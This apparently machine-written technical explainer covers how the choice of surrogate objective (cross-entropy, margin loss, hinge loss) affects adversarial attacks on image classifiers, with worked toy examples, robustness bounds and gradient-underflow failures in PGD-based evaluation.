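# Choosing the objective of an adversarial attack: cross-entropy, logit differences and worst-case robustness

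## What is an adversarial attack trying to maximise?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Neural networks that label ordinary pictures accurately often fail on pictures that someone has altered very slightly, sometimes by less than the eye can notice. An altered picture that makes the classifier fail is called an adversarial example, and a procedure that searches for one is an adversarial attack. Researchers mostly use attacks to test classifiers. They decide in advance which alterations count as small, run the attack on every picture in a test set, and report how often the classifier still gives the right label.

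Most of these attacks use derivatives to decide how to change each pixel, so they need an objective that varies smoothly with the pixels. Whether the classifier gives the wrong label does not vary smoothly, so the attacks maximise a surrogate objective instead. The usual surrogates are cross-entropy, which is the loss that engineers normally minimise when they train a classifier, and differences between the classifier's raw scores. The choice of surrogate partly determines which errors an attack finds, and therefore how robust the classifier appears to be.

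### Scores, probabilities and the perturbation set

Take a classifier with K classes. For an input x it computes K raw scores z_1, …, z_K, the logits, and picks the class with the largest. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the ranking nor the probabilities, so only the gaps between logits matter. Write y for the true class. For each wrong class i, the logit difference is

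d_i = z_i − z_y

The classifier is right when all K − 1 logit differences are negative. This report counts a tie, d_i = 0, as an error, as does *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025), but *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) counts only positive differences as errors. With the definition above, a larger difference is worse for the model. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) instead subtracts the wrong class's logit from the true class's and looks for the smallest difference.

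The perturbation set contains every altered version of x that the attacker may use. Most commonly, each pixel may change by at most ε, independently of the others. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, sets ε at 8/255 of the full brightness range for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. Such limits are meant to be small enough that every version in the set has the same true label as x.

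A toy case makes this concrete. A picture has two pixels, there are three classes, and class 1 is the true one. Let u and v be the changes to the two pixels as fractions of ε, so that each runs from −1 to 1 and the perturbation set is a square. On the unaltered picture the logits are 3, 2 and 1, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose the two logit differences vary across the square like this:

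d_2 = −1 + 1.1u − 0.2v

d_3 = −2 + 0.5u + 1.4v

At the centre of the square, the logit differences are −1 and −2, and the classifier is right. At the corner u = 1, v = −1, they are 0.3 and −2.9, and the classifier picks class 2. The errors fill a thin wedge around that corner, about a twentieth of the square. The classifier never picks class 3 in the square.

### The real goal and its stand-ins

The attacker's goal is to find any input in the perturbation set at which some d_i is at least zero. This means maximising the 0–1 error, which is 1 where the classifier is wrong and 0 where it is right. At the centre of the square the error is 0, and it stays 0 after any small change to u or v. Its derivatives there are zero, so they don't show that the wedge lies to the right. The derivatives are also zero at every other point except on the boundary of the wedge, where the error jumps and has no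 derivative.

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_y) puts it in terms of logit differences:

cross-entropy = −ln p_y = ln(1 + the sum over wrong classes of exp(d_i))

The margin loss keeps only the largest of them:

margin loss = the maximum of d_i over wrong classes i

At the centre of the square, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = 0.408 and the margin loss is −1. Cross-entropy increases when any logit difference increases. The margin loss depends only on the wrong class with the highest logit, but it is zero or more exactly where the classifier errs. Attacks use these functions because they have useful slopes at points where the 0–1 error is flat.

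### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to maximise a surrogate is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name comes from minimisation, although an attack follows the gradient upwards. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives the following general procedure.

1. Start: pick a point in the perturbation set, usually at random.
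2. Gradient: compute the derivative of the surrogate with respect to every pixel.
3. Step: move the pixels in the direction that raises the surrogate. When the limit is per pixel, most attacks use only the sign of each derivative, so every pixel moves by the same amount.
4. Projection: if the step has left the perturbation set, return to the nearest point inside it. For a per-pixel limit this just means clipping each pixel to its allowed range.
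5. Test: check whether the classifier now gives a wrong label. If it does, stop.
6. Otherwise go back to the gradient, for a fixed number of steps, and after that restart from a new point.

In the toy case, an attack using the margin loss starts at the centre and takes steps of 0.5. The largest logit difference there is d_2, whose derivatives are 1.1 with respect to u and −0.2 with respect to v, so the first step increases u and decreases v.

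| Step | u | v | d_2 | d_3 | Margin loss | Cross-entropy | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0.408 | no |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.35 | −2.45 | −0.35 | 0.583 | no |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 | −2.9 | 0.3 | 0.878 | yes |

A third step would land on u = 1.5, v = −1.5, and the projection would bring it straight back to the corner.

The stopping test depends on the predicted label, whatever the value of the surrogate, and this is easy to get wrong in code. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD implementations in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last point of the run even when the model classified it correctly, and discarded misclassified points from earlier steps. A run can reach a misclassified point and then return to correctly classified ones while the surrogate keeps rising. An attack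 that returns only the last point then counts the picture as robust.

The step size also matters. A common setup combines the sign step, cross-entropy and a fixed step size of about ε/10. Gowal and colleagues report that this often gave reasonable results but was never the best setting on any dataset or model they had tried over the previous year. They prefer to start tuning with the margin loss, an adaptive optimiser and a step size that shrinks during the run.

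PGD grew out of a one-step attack that needs much less computation. Szegedy and colleagues, who first reported adversarial examples for image networks in 2013, searched for them with a general-purpose optimiser that balanced cross-entropy against the size of the change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced this search with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel once by the full ε according to the sign of its cross-entropy derivative. They argued that networks behave almost linearly over short distances, and for a two-class logistic regression the single step is exactly the worst perturbation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it drove a shallow softmax classifier to a 99.9% error rate at ε = 0.25. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then compared seven objectives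 for the slightly different task of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. They found a logit difference most effective and ranked cross-entropy last, with a factor of three in quality between best and worst. In their results table, however, cross-entropy did better than this ranking suggests. With randomly chosen target labels and one way of keeping pixels in range, it succeeded on every MNIST image at a mean distortion of 4.35, against 3.47 for the logit difference, while three objectives built from probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55%. A year later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote robust training as a min-max problem, in which the weights are chosen to minimise the average, over training pictures, of the maximum loss over the perturbation set. For the inner maximisation, which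 is an attack, they used PGD on cross-entropy, and that combination became the default for testing as well as for training.

### Upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly over their whole perturbation set. If an attack finds an error, the picture is not robust, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on the altered version. An attack that finds no error may have missed one, so accuracy under attack counts every robust picture and possibly some that are not robust. It is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

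Certification instead tries to prove that all the logit differences stay negative over the entire set. A verifier usually does this by reasoning about a larger, simpler region that contains every output the network can produce (interval bound propagation, the crudest such method, uses a box). If this region contains no error, the picture is robust. An error there is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that output. The share of pictures proved robust, called the certified accuracy, is a lower bound on robust accuracy. If an attack breaks 450 of 1,000 pictures and a verifier proves 400 robust, robust accuracy lies between 40% and 55%, with 150 pictures undecided.

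The direction of the bound reverses when we measure loss instead of accuracy, which causes some confusion. Melis and colleagues explain that an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training optimises an upper bound. Because the attack underestimates the worst-case loss, it overestimates accuracy.

The upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy can meet. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) encoded a network exactly, as an optimisation problem with whole-number variables. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, their solver found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test pictures and a proof of robustness for all the rest, so the classifier's robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%. But the exact problem is NP-hard. In the worst case, the running time of known methods grows very rapidly with the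 size of the network, and exact solvers cannot handle the large models that most people want to test. Croce and colleagues publish only upper bounds on their leaderboard because, they argue, certified bounds often fall far below the true robust accuracy, especially for models not trained with certification in mind. The accuracy of most published robustness figures of this kind therefore depends on the strength of the attack used.

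### Three ways to miss an error

Attacks sometimes miss errors that exist. Tjeng and colleagues' solver found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack on the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. A miss can have three causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The most familiar cause is a failed search: the surrogate's maximum is an error, but PGD doesn't reach it because it takes too few steps, uses the wrong step size, or stops at a lower local maximum. Pintor and colleagues mention two published defences whose evaluations used only 7 and 10 steps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems, and they built a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With cross-entropy as the objective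 in both cases, the usually strongest fixed-step variant left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% over their 43 models, and the self-adjusting version lowered it to 54.00%, a modest gain of 0.84 percentage points.

Mądry and colleagues had already given some reason to expect this. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, although the peaks were far apart. They concluded that other gradient-based methods were unlikely to do much better, but granted that isolated higher peaks could exist. The losses they measured were cross-entropies, so the agreement among restarts is evidence that the search came close to the highest cross-entropy that gradients can find. It doesn't show whether a different objective would have led to an error.

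Pintor and colleagues offer two checks for a failing search. The first is whether the best loss so far was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps. If it was, the attack stopped too early. The second is to remove the limit ε and run the attack again. The attacker can then turn the picture into any other picture, so errors certainly exist, and an attack that finds none is failing for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness.

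Rounding error can also make an attack fail. The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logit differences, and the weights are the probabilities p_i of the wrong classes. If the classifier is extremely confident, the computer rounds these tiny probabilities to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow even though the exact gradient would give one. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure of several earlier attacks on one well-known defence to this rounding in 32-bit numbers. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identifies underflow (numbers too small for the machine to store) and rounding as key sources of error in cross-entropy gradients, and finds that these errors make models look more robust than they are. An input gradient of exactly zero is a sign of this problem, and more restarts will not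 help if the classifier is equally confident everywhere nearby.

The objective itself can also make an attack fail. Even if the search is perfect and the arithmetic exact, the point with the highest surrogate value may be classified correctly while an error exists elsewhere in the set. Robey and colleagues show that this can happen with cross-entropy, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contains a three-class linear example. In the toy case above, cross-entropy peaks at u = v = 1, where both logit differences are −0.1, so the point is still classified correctly and extra steps or restarts would not turn it into an error.

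## When is the input with the highest cross-entropy still classified correctly?

An exact attack always finds the point of highest cross-entropy, but it can still miss an error, as in the two-pixel example. Nobody can run such an attack on a large network, but assuming one lets us work out exactly when using cross-entropy as the objective causes a miss. That depends on the maximum cross-entropy and the number of classes.

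### Thresholds at ln 2 and ln K

Start with a point that the classifier gets wrong. At least one logit difference there is zero or more, so at least one of the terms exp(d_i) is 1 or more, and

cross-entropy = ln(1 + the sum of exp(d_i)) ≥ ln(1 + 1) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693

Any input with cross-entropy below ln 2 is classified correctly, because the true class then has more than half of the probability and no other class can match it. An appendix to *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) proves the result in this form.

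Now take a point that the classifier gets right. All K − 1 logit differences are negative, each term exp(d_i) is below 1, and the sum is below K − 1. So

cross-entropy < ln(1 + (K − 1)) = ln K

and any point with cross-entropy of ln K or more is an error. Between the two thresholds the value of the cross-entropy doesn't settle the matter. Neither threshold can be tightened, as *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* shows by constructing the extreme cases. If the true class ties with one wrong class and all the other scores are very low, the point is an error with cross-entropy barely above ln 2. If all K classes nearly tie and the true class is ahead by a hair, the point is correct with cross-entropy barely below ln K.

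If the perturbation set contains an error, the cross-entropy at that error is at least ln 2, so the maximum over the set is also at least ln 2. If the maximum is ln K or more, the input that attains it is misclassified. An exact cross-entropy attack can therefore miss an existing error only if the maximum is at least ln 2 and less than ln K.

| Classes K | Band of cross-entropy | True class's probability in the band | Logit difference of a missed error stays below |
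|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | empty | none | no misses |
| 3 | 0.693 to 1.099 | 1/2 to 1/3 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.693 to 2.303 | 1/2 to 1/10 | 2.197 |
| 100 | 0.693 to 4.605 | 1/2 to 1/100 | 4.595 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 to 6.908 | 1/2 to 1/1,000 | 6.907 |

With two classes the thresholds coincide, so a misclassified point always has higher cross-entropy than a correctly classified one. The problem can therefore arise only with three or more classes.

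The last column shows how bad a missed error can be. The cross-entropy at a missed error can't exceed the maximum, which is below ln K, so exp(d_i) is below K − 1 and d_i is below ln(K − 1). With ten classes, this allows quite blatant errors. For example, at one point the true class might have probability 0.101 while the nine wrong classes share the rest equally, with just under 0.1 each. This point is classified correctly, and its cross-entropy is 2.293. At a second point, the true class might have probability 0.102 and a single wrong class 0.898. This point is misclassified, but its cross-entropy is only 2.283, so an exact attack choosing between the two would return the first.

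The thresholds are also somewhat useful with imperfect attacks. Suppose a PGD run finds no misclassified input, and the highest cross-entropy it reaches is 0.5. If the perturbation set does contain a misclassified input, that input has a higher cross-entropy than any the run found, so the run failed to find the maximum, and more steps or restarts might help. If the highest value is 1.5 on a ten-class problem, the run may have found the true maximum and still missed an error. A failed run cannot reach ln K or above, because an input with that cross-entropy would be misclassified.

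How often real maxima fall in the band probably depends on how the model was trained. Mądry and colleagues found that attacks reached much lower final losses on adversarially trained networks than on normally trained ones. On a normally trained network, an attack usually raises the cross-entropy so high that the input must be misclassified. The band should therefore matter mainly for models with some robustness, which are the ones people most want to measure.

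### A triangle of reachable outputs

In the two-pixel example, only one of the two wrong classes could ever win. A symmetrical example makes the cause easier to see. There are again three classes, and class 1 is the true one. As the input ranges over its perturbation set, the network produces a whole set of outputs, the reachable set, and each output can be drawn as a point with coordinates (d_2, d_3). Suppose that the reachable set is a triangle with its interior, and that its corners are

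A = (−0.1, −0.1), B = (0.3, −2), C = (−2, 0.3)

(A purely linear classifier would turn the square of pixel changes into a parallelogram. Adding a single rectified linear unit, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, is enough to fold the square into a triangle.)

| Corner | p_1 (true) | p_2 | p_3 | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
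| A | 0.356 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 1.033 | −0.1 | 1, correct |
| B | 0.402 | 0.543 | 0.054 | 0.910 | 0.3 | 2, error |
| C | 0.402 | 0.054 | 0.543 | 0.910 | 0.3 | 3, error |

Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logit differences, so we only need to compare the corners to find its maximum over the triangle. Every point of the triangle is a weighted average of A, B and C, and convexity means that its cross-entropy is at most the same weighted average of the corner values, which cannot exceed the highest of them. (As a function of the pixels, cross-entropy is generally not convex, which is why the search is hard in practice.) The maximum is therefore 1.033, at A, and the exact attack returns this correctly classified point even though B and C are misclassified. The value lies inside the three-class band, as it must.

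The highest cross-entropy of any error in the triangle is 0.941, slightly higher than at B or C but well below 1.033. It occurs at (0, −0.575), where class 2 ties with the true class and the errors begin along the edge from A to B.

The margin loss is convex as well, so it also peaks at a corner, but at B or C, where it is 0.3.

Going from A to B raises d_2 by 0.4 and lowers d_3 by 1.9. In the cross-entropy formula, the term for class 2 grows by 0.445, from 0.905 to 1.350, while the term for class 3 shrinks by 0.770, from 0.905 to 0.135. The sum falls, so the cross-entropy falls too. But class 2 has overtaken class 1, so the predicted label changes regardless of how far class 3 has dropped.

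Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, not on how the wrong classes divide the rest. The wrong classes have a combined probability of 64.4% at A and 59.8% at B. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy selects the input with the larger total, even if that total is split so evenly that the input is still classified correctly. It can therefore favor spreading probability over several wrong classes, although an error requires one of them to become more probable than the true class.

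*On the Separability of Classes with the Cross-Entropy Loss Function* (2019) contains a threshold that takes the split into account. The paper uses it to estimate how many examples of a class a network labels correctly, but it also works for a single point. Let κ be the total probability of the wrong classes divided by the probability of the strongest one. If one wrong class has everything, κ is 1; if all of them share equally, κ is K − 1. The strongest wrong class then has probability (1 − p_y)/κ, and the classifier is right when p_y is larger than this, which rearranges to

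cross-entropy < ln(1 + κ)

With κ = 1 the right-hand side is ln 2, and with κ = K − 1 it is ln K, so both earlier thresholds are special cases. At A, κ is 2 and the cross-entropy of 1.033 is below the threshold of 1.099. At B, κ is 1.10 and the cross-entropy of 0.910 is above the threshold of 0.742. The formula also suggests that the band is narrower in practice than the table implies for large K. If a picture has only four serious rivals to the true class and the other 995 classes get almost no probability, κ is at most about 4, and a correctly classified point can't have a cross-entropy much above ln 5 = 1.609.

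A worse optimiser may do better on this triangle because B is a local maximum of cross-entropy. Along the edge from A to B, cross-entropy falls to about 0.890 roughly two thirds of the way and then rises to 0.910. An ascent that starts near B can get stuck there, and a properly written attack will report the error because it checks the predicted label at every step. Only an optimiser that always reaches the global maximum is certain to end at A. Random restarts can therefore partly make up for using cross-entropy as the objective, though how much they help depends on where the starting points fall.

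*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a similar case for attacks on a network's intermediate values. The point that exactly maximises cross-entropy is classified correctly, while maximising each of the two logit differences separately gives two misclassified points. Like the triangle, the drawing is schematic and shows only that such a reachable set is possible.

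### A pair of probability vectors and a linear classifier

Robey and colleagues give two further constructions. The first consists of two probability vectors with no network behind them (the paper calls them logits but computes the loss as if they were probabilities). In the first vector, the true class has probability 1/K plus a small offset, one wrong class has 1/K minus the offset, and every other class has exactly 1/K. In the second, the true class has 0.5 minus the offset, one wrong class has 0.5 plus the offset, and the rest have nothing. With ten classes and an offset of 0.01, these are

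- true class 0.11, one wrong class 0.09, the other eight 0.10 each: correct, with cross-entropy −ln 0.11 = 2.207;
- true class 0.49, one wrong class 0.51, the other eight 0: an error, with cross-entropy −ln 0.49 = 0.713.

The two vectors' cross-entropies are near opposite ends of the band, so the gap between them is close to the largest possible with ten classes. As the number of classes K grows and the offset shrinks, the cross-entropy of the correctly classified vector grows without limit, while that of the misclassified vector stays near ln 2.

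The correct vector has the higher cross-entropy only if the offset is below 1/4 − 1/(2K) for K classes, so Robey and colleagues' conclusion that an adversary maximising cross-entropy will always choose this first vector is too strong. With ten classes, the limit of 0.2 has no effect, because an offset above 0.1 would make one of the probabilities negative. With three classes, the limit is 0.083. With two classes and the same offset as before, the cross-entropies are −ln 0.51 = 0.673 for the correct vector and 0.713 for the error, so the attack chooses the error.

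Two vectors on their own don't show that any classifier produces both within one perturbation set. The second construction, in an appendix to the same paper, supplies a classifier that fails in this way. It is linear, with two input numbers x_1 and x_2 and three classes, of which the first is true:

z_1 = −x_2, z_2 = −x_1, z_3 = x_1

The original input is (0, −1), where the logits are 1, 0 and 0. The attacker may move it by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.8, so the perturbation set is a disc.

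Maximizing cross-entropy moves the input straight up to (0, −0.2), where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0. The cross-entropy is ln(1 + 2e^(−0.2)) = 0.970, and the classifier is still right. (One line of the paper's calculation has the wrong sign on an input coordinate, but its logits are correct.) Maximizing d_3 moves the input diagonally to about (0.566, −0.434), where the logits are 0.434, −0.566 and 0.566. Class 3 now has the largest logit by 0.131, so the input is misclassified, although the cross-entropy is only 0.920.

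The paper finds the cross-entropy maximum by looking at a plot, but a short calculation confirms it. If the attacker moves sideways by a and uses the remaining distance to move up, maximising cross-entropy is the same as maximising

ln(e^a + e^(−a)) + √(0.64 − a²)

For positive a, the derivative is tanh(a) − a/√(0.64 − a²). Since tanh(a) is less than a and a/√(0.64 − a²) is greater than a, the derivative is negative, so any step to the right lowers the cross-entropy. By symmetry, so does any step to the left.

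In logit differences, this example resembles the triangle. The reachable set is a disc of radius 1.131 around (−1, −1). Cross-entropy is highest at the disc's closest point to the origin, (−0.2, −0.2), where both wrong classes have risen equally but neither has overtaken the correct class. The errors are in two thin slivers to either side, where one wrong class has risen without the other. The same failure occurs at attack distances other than 0.8. The first errors appear at a distance of 0.707, but the cross-entropy maximum is still classified correctly until the distance reaches 1. At every distance in between, an exact cross-entropy attack misses the errors and wrongly labels the input robust.

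### Two versions of a CIFAR-10 picture

These examples were all constructed for the purpose. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from CIFAR-10 images. It gives the classifier's full output for two altered versions of the same picture, both within 8/255 of the original at every pixel.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the true class | 1.438 | 2.864 |
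| Logit of the strongest wrong class | 1.036 | 3.367 |
| Logit difference | −0.402 | 0.503 |
| Probability of the true class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Probability of the strongest wrong class | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Probability of the other eight classes together | 49.51% | 7.81% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Result | correct | error |

The strongest wrong class is the same in both versions. In the first, half of the probability is spread over eight classes that each have far too little to be predicted, which raises the cross-entropy above that of the misclassified version. Liu and colleagues call such points "non-adversarial examples with high loss values" and conclude that a high loss is not sufficient for a successful attack. This is true within the band, but a loss at or above ln 10 = 2.303 is sufficient.

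This single pair shows that the wrong ordering happens in practice, but not that an exact attack would fail on this picture. For that, version 1 would need to have the highest cross-entropy in the whole perturbation set, which Liu and colleagues don't claim. A misclassified input with a cross-entropy above 1.196 may well exist elsewhere in the set. The pair also doesn't show how common the problem is, and finding out requires running attacks with different objectives on many pictures.

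### Is the upper bound to blame?

Robey and colleagues explain this in general terms. Engineers train a classifier to make few errors by minimising a surrogate loss that is an upper bound on the 0–1 error. The error can't exceed the bound, so lowering the bound far enough also lowers the error. An attacker wants to raise the error, but maximising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that. Robey and colleagues write that the loss can be arbitrarily large while the classification error is zero, and conclude that the attacker should maximise a lower bound on the error instead.

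This is a correct warning that an attacker gets no guarantee from a surrogate just because it is an upper bound, but it doesn't explain very well what is wrong with cross-entropy.

Cross-entropy in natural logarithms is not an upper bound on the 0–1 error. At B in the triangle, for example, the 0–1 error is 1 and the cross-entropy is 0.910. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) proves a bound of this kind for two classes, assuming that the surrogate loss is at least 1 when the classes tie. Two-class cross-entropy is ln 2 at a tie, so it has to be divided by ln 2 first, which is equivalent to using logarithms to base 2. Every misclassified input then has a loss of at least 1, and the bound holds for any number of classes. This lets a defender conclude that an average cross-entropy of 0.07, before the division, guarantees an error rate of at most about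 10%. Dividing by a constant doesn't move the maximum, however, so the attack still misses the same errors.

Some upper bounds on the 0–1 error don't have this problem. One is the hinge loss applied to the margin, which is 1 plus the margin loss, or zero if that sum is negative. It is at least 1 for every error and less than 1 for every correct point, so its exact maximum is an error whenever one exists. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* covers the hinge loss as one of a family of losses that are never lower for an error than for a correct point.

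Maximizing a lower bound on the 0–1 error can also lead to an input that is still classified correctly. For example, minus the probability of the true class is never positive, so it is a lower bound on the 0–1 error. But it rises exactly when cross-entropy rises, so it has its maximum at the same point. Liu and colleagues use it for the first stage of their attack, then switch to an objective that compares the true class with its strongest rival.

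| Objective | At A (correct) | At B (error) | Relation to the 0–1 error | Exact attack returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.033 | 0.910 | neither bound | A |
| Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 | 1.490 | 1.313 | upper bound | A |
| Minus the true class's probability | −0.356 | −0.402 | lower bound | A |
| Margin loss | −0.1 | 0.3 | neither bound | B or C |
| Hinge loss on the margin | 0.9 | 1.3 | upper bound | B or C |

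An exact attack needs an objective that scores every error higher than every correct point. This matters more than whether the objective bounds the error from above or below. Cross-entropy doesn't meet this requirement with three or more classes, because its lowest scores for errors are near ln 2 and its highest scores for correct points are near ln K. The margin loss does meet it, with zero separating errors from correct points. Robey and colleagues' attack, BETA, also meets it because it maximises logit differences. Their remedy is therefore sound, although their explanation of the fault is not quite right.

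Whether a loss passes the test depends only on its exact maximum, but a real attack has to search for that maximum by following gradients. The hinge loss, for example, is constant at zero wherever the true class leads by more than 1, so an attack that starts from a confidently classified picture has no gradient to follow.

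## Why do cross-entropy attacks stall on confident models?

Attacks try to maximize cross-entropy by following its gradient, which becomes tiny when a classifier is very confident in the true class. Whether this stops an attack depends on how the attack uses the gradient and how the computer rounds small numbers.

### How the gradient shrinks

Cross-entropy is ln(1 + the sum of exp(d_i)). Its derivative contains one fraction for each wrong class, exp(d_i) divided by 1 + the sum, and this fraction is the class's probability p_i. So

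gradient of cross-entropy = the sum over wrong classes of p_i × (gradient of d_i)

In the two-pixel example, the weights p_i at the centre are 0.245 for class 2 and 0.090 for class 3. The gradients of d_2 and d_3 are (1.1, −0.2) and (0.5, 1.4), so the gradient of cross-entropy is (0.314, 0.077). Both components are positive, so a sign step moves right and up, towards the corner where cross-entropy peaks and the classifier is still correct. The first step with the margin loss went right and down, towards the points the classifier gets wrong.

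The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logit differences, and the weights add up to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class. If p_y is 0.9, the weights add up to 0.1. If only one other class has a non-negligible probability and the true class leads it by 10 logits, they add up to about 0.000045, and with a lead of 20 logits, to about 0.000000002. The logit differences may still be as sensitive to the pixels as before, but cross-entropy multiplies their gradients by these tiny weights.

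This shrinking does no harm to an attack that uses only the sign of each derivative, because a derivative of 10⁻⁹ moves a pixel as far as a derivative of 1. An attack that multiplies the raw gradient by a step size stalls much sooner, because its steps shrink with the gradient.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences and found that cross-entropy had stalled in the original evaluation of one of them, a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. The paper proposing the detector reported that, at a distortion of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with the margin loss. Tramèr and colleagues note that success rates with the two objectives typically differ by a few percentage points or less, so they suspected the implementation and read the code. The PGD code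 didn't take the sign of the gradient or normalise it in any other way.

They attribute the gap to the size of the gradients. The norm of the cross-entropy gradient is often 10⁻⁵ or lower on confident inputs, but can reach 1 on inputs where the top two classes nearly tie. The norm of the margin-loss gradient tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten. With a step size of 0.01, a thousand raw steps along a gradient of norm 10⁻⁵ move a pixel by at most 0.0001, a thousandth of the permitted distortion.

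A gradient of 10⁻⁵ is far too large for a computer to round to zero, so the usual sign step would have removed this obstacle. The 8.5% and 32% figures are therefore poor evidence of how much the objective matters in a properly written attack.

### When the gradient becomes exactly zero

The sign of a tiny positive number is 1, but the sign of zero is zero. In single precision, the common 32-bit number format, the smallest positive number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. If the true class leads a wrong class by Δ logits and is close to certain, the wrong class has a probability of about e^(−Δ). This falls to the smallest available number at

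Δ = 149 × ln 2 ≈ 103.28

and a slightly larger lead gives zero. In 2023, Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, gave the same threshold for single precision, along with 16.64 for half precision (16 bits) and 744.44 for double precision (64 bits). Some hardware replaces the very smallest numbers with zero, which lowers the single-precision threshold to about 87.

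In single precision, part of the cross-entropy gradient disappears once the true class leads by about 17 logits. Croce and Hein write the gradient with a separate term for the true class's logit, weighted by p_y − 1, and common software computes it in this form. Near 1, single precision can't represent differences much smaller than 6 × 10⁻⁸, so at this lead p_y rounds to 1 and the weight becomes zero. The attack can still raise the logits of the wrong classes, but the gradient no longer contains any information about how to lower the true one.

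If the probabilities of all the wrong classes round to zero, PGD stays at its random starting point. The measured "robust accuracy" is then close to the accuracy on randomly perturbed images.

### The same predictions at a different scale

Multiplying all logits by the same positive constant leaves their order unchanged, so the new classifier makes the same prediction for every input and is exactly as robust as the old one. However, the scaling changes the size of the logit differences and of the weights in the cross-entropy gradient. The two-pixel example shows how this affects an attack that starts at the centre.

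| Logits multiplied by | d_2 and d_3 | p_2 in single precision | Exact gradient in u and v | First sign step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, −2 | 0.245 | 0.314, 0.077 | right and up |
| 10 | −10, −20 | 0.000045 | 0.00050, −0.000091 | right and down |
| 1,000 | −1,000, −2,000 | 0 | both smaller than 10⁻⁴³⁰ | none |

Multiplying the logits by 10 helps the attack, although multiplying them by 1,000 disables it. At 10 times the original scale, class 2 has almost all of the weight, so the gradient points in nearly the same direction as that of the margin loss. Even doubling the logits moves the maximum cross-entropy in the square to the misclassified point u = 1, v = −1, where it is 1.039, compared with 0.970 at the correctly classified corner. A larger scale can therefore correct the fault in the objective, but if the scale is too large, rounding makes the gradient zero.

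Croce and Hein tested how the scale of the logits affects an attack on a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each time ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy at ε = 0.031 on 1,000 test images. At the original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

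In their results for the full test set, the model's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 81.30%. With cross-entropy, six versions of PGD with different step sizes and momentum settings, and Croce and Hein's self-adjusting version, all left it at 78.94%. With the margin loss, the best of the six lowered it to 40.21%. Square Attack, which tries random changes without using gradients, lowered it to 47.99%. Since this random search lowered accuracy about 31 points further than the cross-entropy attacks did, their failure was almost certainly due to the gradients they used.

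Yu and Xu later measured the gap between the top two logits on the same model and found gaps in the thousands, on a scale that extends to about 25,000. Double precision would not have prevented the attack from stalling, because it can only handle gaps up to 744. Dividing the logits by 1,000 reduces a gap of 10,000 to 10, which even half precision can handle.

Dividing the logits doesn't always help this much. Another defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied sets each class's logit to the negative distance from a fixed centre for that class. The largest logit tended to be near 0 and the others near −200, so far apart that the other classes' probabilities round to zero in single precision. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered the model's accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then replaced cross-entropy with the squared distance between the network's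 features and a class's centre, which they minimised for each class in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5%, so dividing the logits had left most of the apparent robustness in place.

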